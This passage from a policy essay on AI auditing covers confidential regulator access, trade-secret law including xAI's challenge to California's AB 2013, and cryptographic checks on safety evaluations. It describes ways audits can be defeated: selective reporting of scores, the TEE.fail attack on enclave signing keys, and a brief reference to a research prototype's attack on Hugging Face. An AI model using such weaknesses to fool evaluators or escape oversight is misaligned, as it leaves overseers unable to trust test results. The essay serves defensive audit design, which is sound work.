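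Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied by letter the same day. He recognized the case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Distinguishing between publication and confidential access seems right, because members of Parliament don't build AI models. The remaining danger is a leak, which Anthropic could make less likely by letting a few members read the report in a secure room without copying it. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress go further and subpoena the full report, along with everything else Anthropic knows about the subject.

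Nuclear regulators have combined public rules with secret details for decades. In the US, a public regulation describes in general terms the attackers a nuclear power plant must be able to stop, but the exact details are secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years. Inspectors with security clearances see the plant's defenses, and the commission publishes an unclassified summary of its security inspections every year. In defense, a government agency inspects about 10,000 companies that have access to classified information. These companies follow public rules but keep most of their detailed security plans private.

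Confidential inspection can still miss obvious failures. In March 2007, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a letter alleging that guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. It passed the allegation to the plant's operator, which found no evidence. A guard then filmed colleagues asleep, and the NRC investigated after a television station obtained the video that September. An AI regulator would need to investigate some warnings itself and publish enough about the results for others to notice if it had failed.

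Sharing secrets with outsiders also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near-misses.

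This is a serious reason to control how auditors see information. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarize records that are too sensitive to share directly, but the auditor would need a way to check the summaries. Companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, so they can't reasonably claim that no outsider may see them.

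### What counts as a trade secret?

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal law from 2016, the owner of a trade secret must take steps to protect the information. The information must also be valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

A new filter design could meet both conditions. A record showing that staff forgot to switch the filter on probably wouldn't, because a rival couldn't use it to make a better product. Rivals can lawfully discover a secret independently or work it out by examining a product they obtained legally. The act protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected legal violation.

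Companies need some reward for developing good controls, but the public benefits when rivals copy them. Volvo patented the modern three-point seat belt around 1960 and let other carmakers use it for free. An AI company could similarly publish how a safety filter works and keep the expensive training data and final weights secret. If it withheld the whole design, other companies might spend months solving the same safety problem while their models were in use.

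Disclosure laws can apply to trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide safety data that Monsanto had given regulators. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government may not take without compensation. It found that disclosure could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data. But a company that submitted data after the law specified what the government could disclose had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. Legislatures therefore have more freedom to require disclosure if they set clear rules in advance.

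Lawmakers' power to require disclosure is limited. In 2002, a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients in each brand of tobacco product. The companies had spent heavily to protect those recipes, and the state hadn't shown that publishing them would do enough for public health. An AI law that required companies to publish complete filter weights could face the same objection, but a law that required them to publish failure rates would be easier to defend.

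### xAI's challenge to California

xAI's lawsuit against California tests these limits. A state law that took effect on January 1, 2026, known as AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no general clause that lets companies redact trade secrets.

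xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. Its case for secrecy is commercial. Knowing which datasets a company chose and how it cleaned them could help a rival build a similar model.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law with a preliminary injunction. He accepted that details about training data could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its secrets too generally and hadn't shown that its datasets or cleaning methods differed from those of its competitors. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

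The ruling shows that companies can't expect a judge to accept a trade secret claim without an explanation of what is secret and why a rival would value it. A company might need to give the judge that explanation privately. The dispute is also a poor guide to the disclosure of safety failures, because the fact that a safeguard failed, unlike training data, usually doesn't help make a commercial product.

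Free speech law may also limit what companies can be required to disclose. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought those provisions probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A law requiring an AI company to state whether it ran a test would raise fewer problems than one requiring its opinion on a disputed political question.

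### Who could see what?

The table below proposes how to divide access, using a biology filter as the main example. "Regulator" means officials who work under suitable security rules, and "auditor" means an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality.

| Information | Strongest reason for secrecy | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That the control exists | Attackers could prepare for it, though they would discover most filters when blocked | Yes, with rare exceptions for hidden monitors | Yes | Yes |
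| Its purpose and which users it covers | A detailed account could point attackers to dangerous techniques or gaps | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Test results | They could reveal a weakness that the company hasn't fixed | Yes, after a limited delay if necessary | Yes, immediately | Yes, immediately |
| Operating detail, such as the blocking score or filter weights | Attackers could plan around it, and rivals could copy costly work | No | Yes, in a secure setting when needed | Yes, on the company's premises |
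| Current test questions | They could enter training data or help someone make a weapon | No; harmless ones after replacement | Yes, for specialists | Yes, for specialists |
| Passwords and encryption keys | Anyone who has them could get in | No | No | No, but the auditor can check how the company protects them |

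## Can a claim be proved without revealing what lies behind it?

When an auditor inspects a filter's settings or a set of secret test questions, everyone else has to take the auditor's word for what they contain. Three techniques from cryptography reduce how much people must take on trust. With a hash commitment, a company publishes a short fingerprint of a file so an auditor can later check that the file hasn't changed. A trusted execution environment is sealed hardware that runs an agreed test on a secret model and signs the result. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computer carried out a stated computation, without revealing the secret inputs.

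### Fingerprinting a test before release

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string.

Suppose a company has 500 secret biology questions, and its new model gives dangerous answers to 15 of them. A hash commitment would work like this:

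1. Before release, the company puts the questions and scoring rules in one file, the model's weights and settings in another, and the score in a third.
2. It computes a fingerprint of each file and publishes all three in a public log that records the date.
3. A year later, an auditor visits the company, receives the files and computes the fingerprints again.
4. If they match the log, the company had exactly these files before release, and the auditor can rerun the test.

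Only 501 scores are possible, so anyone could work out the one in the score file by computing the fingerprint of each and seeing which matched. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the file and shows that number only to the auditor.

A dated fingerprint would have helped in the dispute over when Google finished its additional evaluations of Deep Think. If Google had logged a fingerprint of the results before launch, it could later have proved to an auditor that the results existed by then, without publishing them.

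A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the score is true, since the company could have made up the score. Rerunning the test would expose a big lie but perhaps not a small one. As Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026), a model's calculations vary slightly with the software and with how the computer groups requests, and one changed word can alter the rest of an answer. If the company reported 15 dangerous answers and the rerun produced 17, the auditor couldn't tell whether the company had lied or the results had simply varied. A company could also log several scores and later produce only the file it liked, so the log should allow only one entry per model and test.

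### Running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, ties the score to the test that produced it. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't normally read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains why outsiders can trust the result. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign fingerprints of the software in the enclave. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

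Suppose the 500 questions now belong to an outside evaluator who doesn't want the company to see them. The steps below combine the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* with the signed public record that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose in *Attestable Audits* (2025).

1. The company and the evaluator agree on software that can run the test but can't send out anything except the result.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the software. Both check the chip's signed fingerprints against the version they agreed on.
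3. The company sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. Both approve the final code, and the enclave runs the test.
5. The enclave releases the score, signed together with fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring code. It then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

| | What they see with a hash commitment | What they see with an enclave |
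| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Everything, because it runs its own test | Its weights and, if both sides agree, the score |
| The auditor or evaluator | Only the fingerprints before the audit, then all three files | Its questions and the score, but not the weights |
| The public | Three fingerprints and a date | The score and signed fingerprints, if the two sides publish them |

The first step is difficult because the code that runs a model can be as secret as its weights. Trask and colleagues propose letting a company hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved basic operations, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions.

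### Enclave trials so far

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the participants ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. Moving files and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

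Schnabl and colleagues tested a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Their enclaves had no graphics chips, which AI models normally run on, so the model produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the graphics chip cost $0.12. Most of the difference came from the type of chip, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, so an audit of a compressed model can understate what the full model can do.

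The most advanced trial used a company's secret model and secret test questions. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, used questions that no model had ever processed. They came from the benchmark organization MLCommons and covered topics such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in the Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers.

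The hardware probably slowed the test very little. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that an enclave on this kind of chip slows computing by less than 5%, and they consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. But Flash Lite is small enough to fit on one chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and nobody has yet run this kind of test on a large group of linked enclaves.

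The technical report is more cautious than Google's announcement, which says without qualification that Google can't see the questions. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect or restrict all of Gemini's code, because removing all the proprietary components was too much work for the pilot. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report. Normally, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, but in this trial the cloud provider was also the company under test. The pilot protects well against questions leaking into training data by accident, but less well against a company determined to cheat.

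Enclaves can also fail. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent servers, including some with the Intel technology in Google's pilot. Someone with such a key could sign a result that no enclave had produced. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is a good reason to run important tests in a neutral data center. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware. Faking the result would then require breaking every enclave, although breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the weights or the questions.

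### Proving a computation with mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who qualifies for a benefit by proving that their income is below $30,000 without revealing the income itself.

A model's answer comes from billions of additions and multiplications. The company turns these into equations, commits to the numbers in them and answers random checks. The checks work because two different polynomial curves of degree one million can meet at no more than a million points. If a false calculation produces the wrong curve and the checker picks one of 10^37 points at random, the company has at most a 1 in 10^31 chance of passing the check. The company also mixes in random numbers so that its answers to the checks don't reveal the weights.

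These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) described them as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still rated them "Requires R&D" and found no such product from the four vendors it studied. On November 2, Anthropic published FlashProve, which takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as an ordinary run, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, not on a Claude model.

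The table compares four systems. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for zkLLMPoT come from the paper *zkLLMPoT* (2026). The other figures come from Solberg, who built Sable and so has a stake in the comparison.

| System | Model's parameters | Proving speed | What it proves | Hides the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
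| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | The model's output for one input | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 to 13 billion | 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens, plus time to commit to the weights | A score on test text | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | A whole reply | No |

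Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. 500 such proofs would cost $32 and take one graphics chip about 13 hours, which is cheap for a safety test. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so a company couldn't use it for a secret model without gradually leaking the weights. It has also handled at most 16,384 tokens at a time, far too few for a test in which an AI agent works on its own for hours.

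Another obstacle besides speed is that the proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve both convert the model into a slightly different one. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model gives the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its versions of two other models score within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A proof about the converted model applies exactly to what customers use only if the company serves them that model.

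*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also tests a method that needs less computing power. The company commits to the whole computation and reveals only a small part of it for checking. A check takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the checker sees some of the weights.

For safety tests, zkLLMPoT comes closest to what an auditor needs, because a company can use it to prove a score without revealing the model. However, the company still sees the test questions, because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. With today's systems, an evaluator who wants to keep the questions from the company therefore needs an enclave.

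### What a valid proof leaves open

Hash commitments can settle claims about what a document contains. If a company logged a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each version of its framework, anyone with an old copy could prove it was genuine.

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are most useful for verifying claims about test results. They can show that a particular model got a certain score on a given set of questions, but the questions may still be too easy or measure the wrong thing. They also can't show that an expert's judgment was right, and Anthropic's verdicts on biological weapons depend heavily on such judgments. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff assessed the model's answers themselves, so the enclave's signature couldn't verify their grading.

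Companies can also choose which valid results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, in which one leading developer tested 27 private versions and published the best score. Proving all 27 scores correct would not have prevented this selection. A proof about one model also can't show that the company has no more dangerous model, such as the research prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

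A test in an enclave also doesn't show that customers get the model that passed. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the public service in enclaves too, so that each reply comes with a signed link to the audited model and its score. Proofs like FlashProve's could do a similar job without special hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. But users would need proof that both the model and the filters ran. They could also check only their own conversations, so they couldn't have discovered that Anthropic's filters were missing its contractors' conversations.

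These techniques are much less useful for proving that staff followed a procedure. A dated fingerprint can show that an approval form existed before a release, but not that the manager who signed it had read the test results. Fingerprinting also requires a file, so it cannot show that an employee objected if the company never recorded the objection.

An evaluator could use an enclave to attack a company's filter without showing the company the attacks. Since the company couldn't tune the filter to block them, a low attack success rate would be stronger evidence that the filter works, though it wouldn't guarantee that other attacks would fail.

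No cryptographic technique can prove that a company would stop if a model crossed a threshold. A company could log a fingerprint of its threshold before testing, so an auditor could tell whether it had changed the threshold after seeing the score. But the company could still release a model that crossed the threshold.
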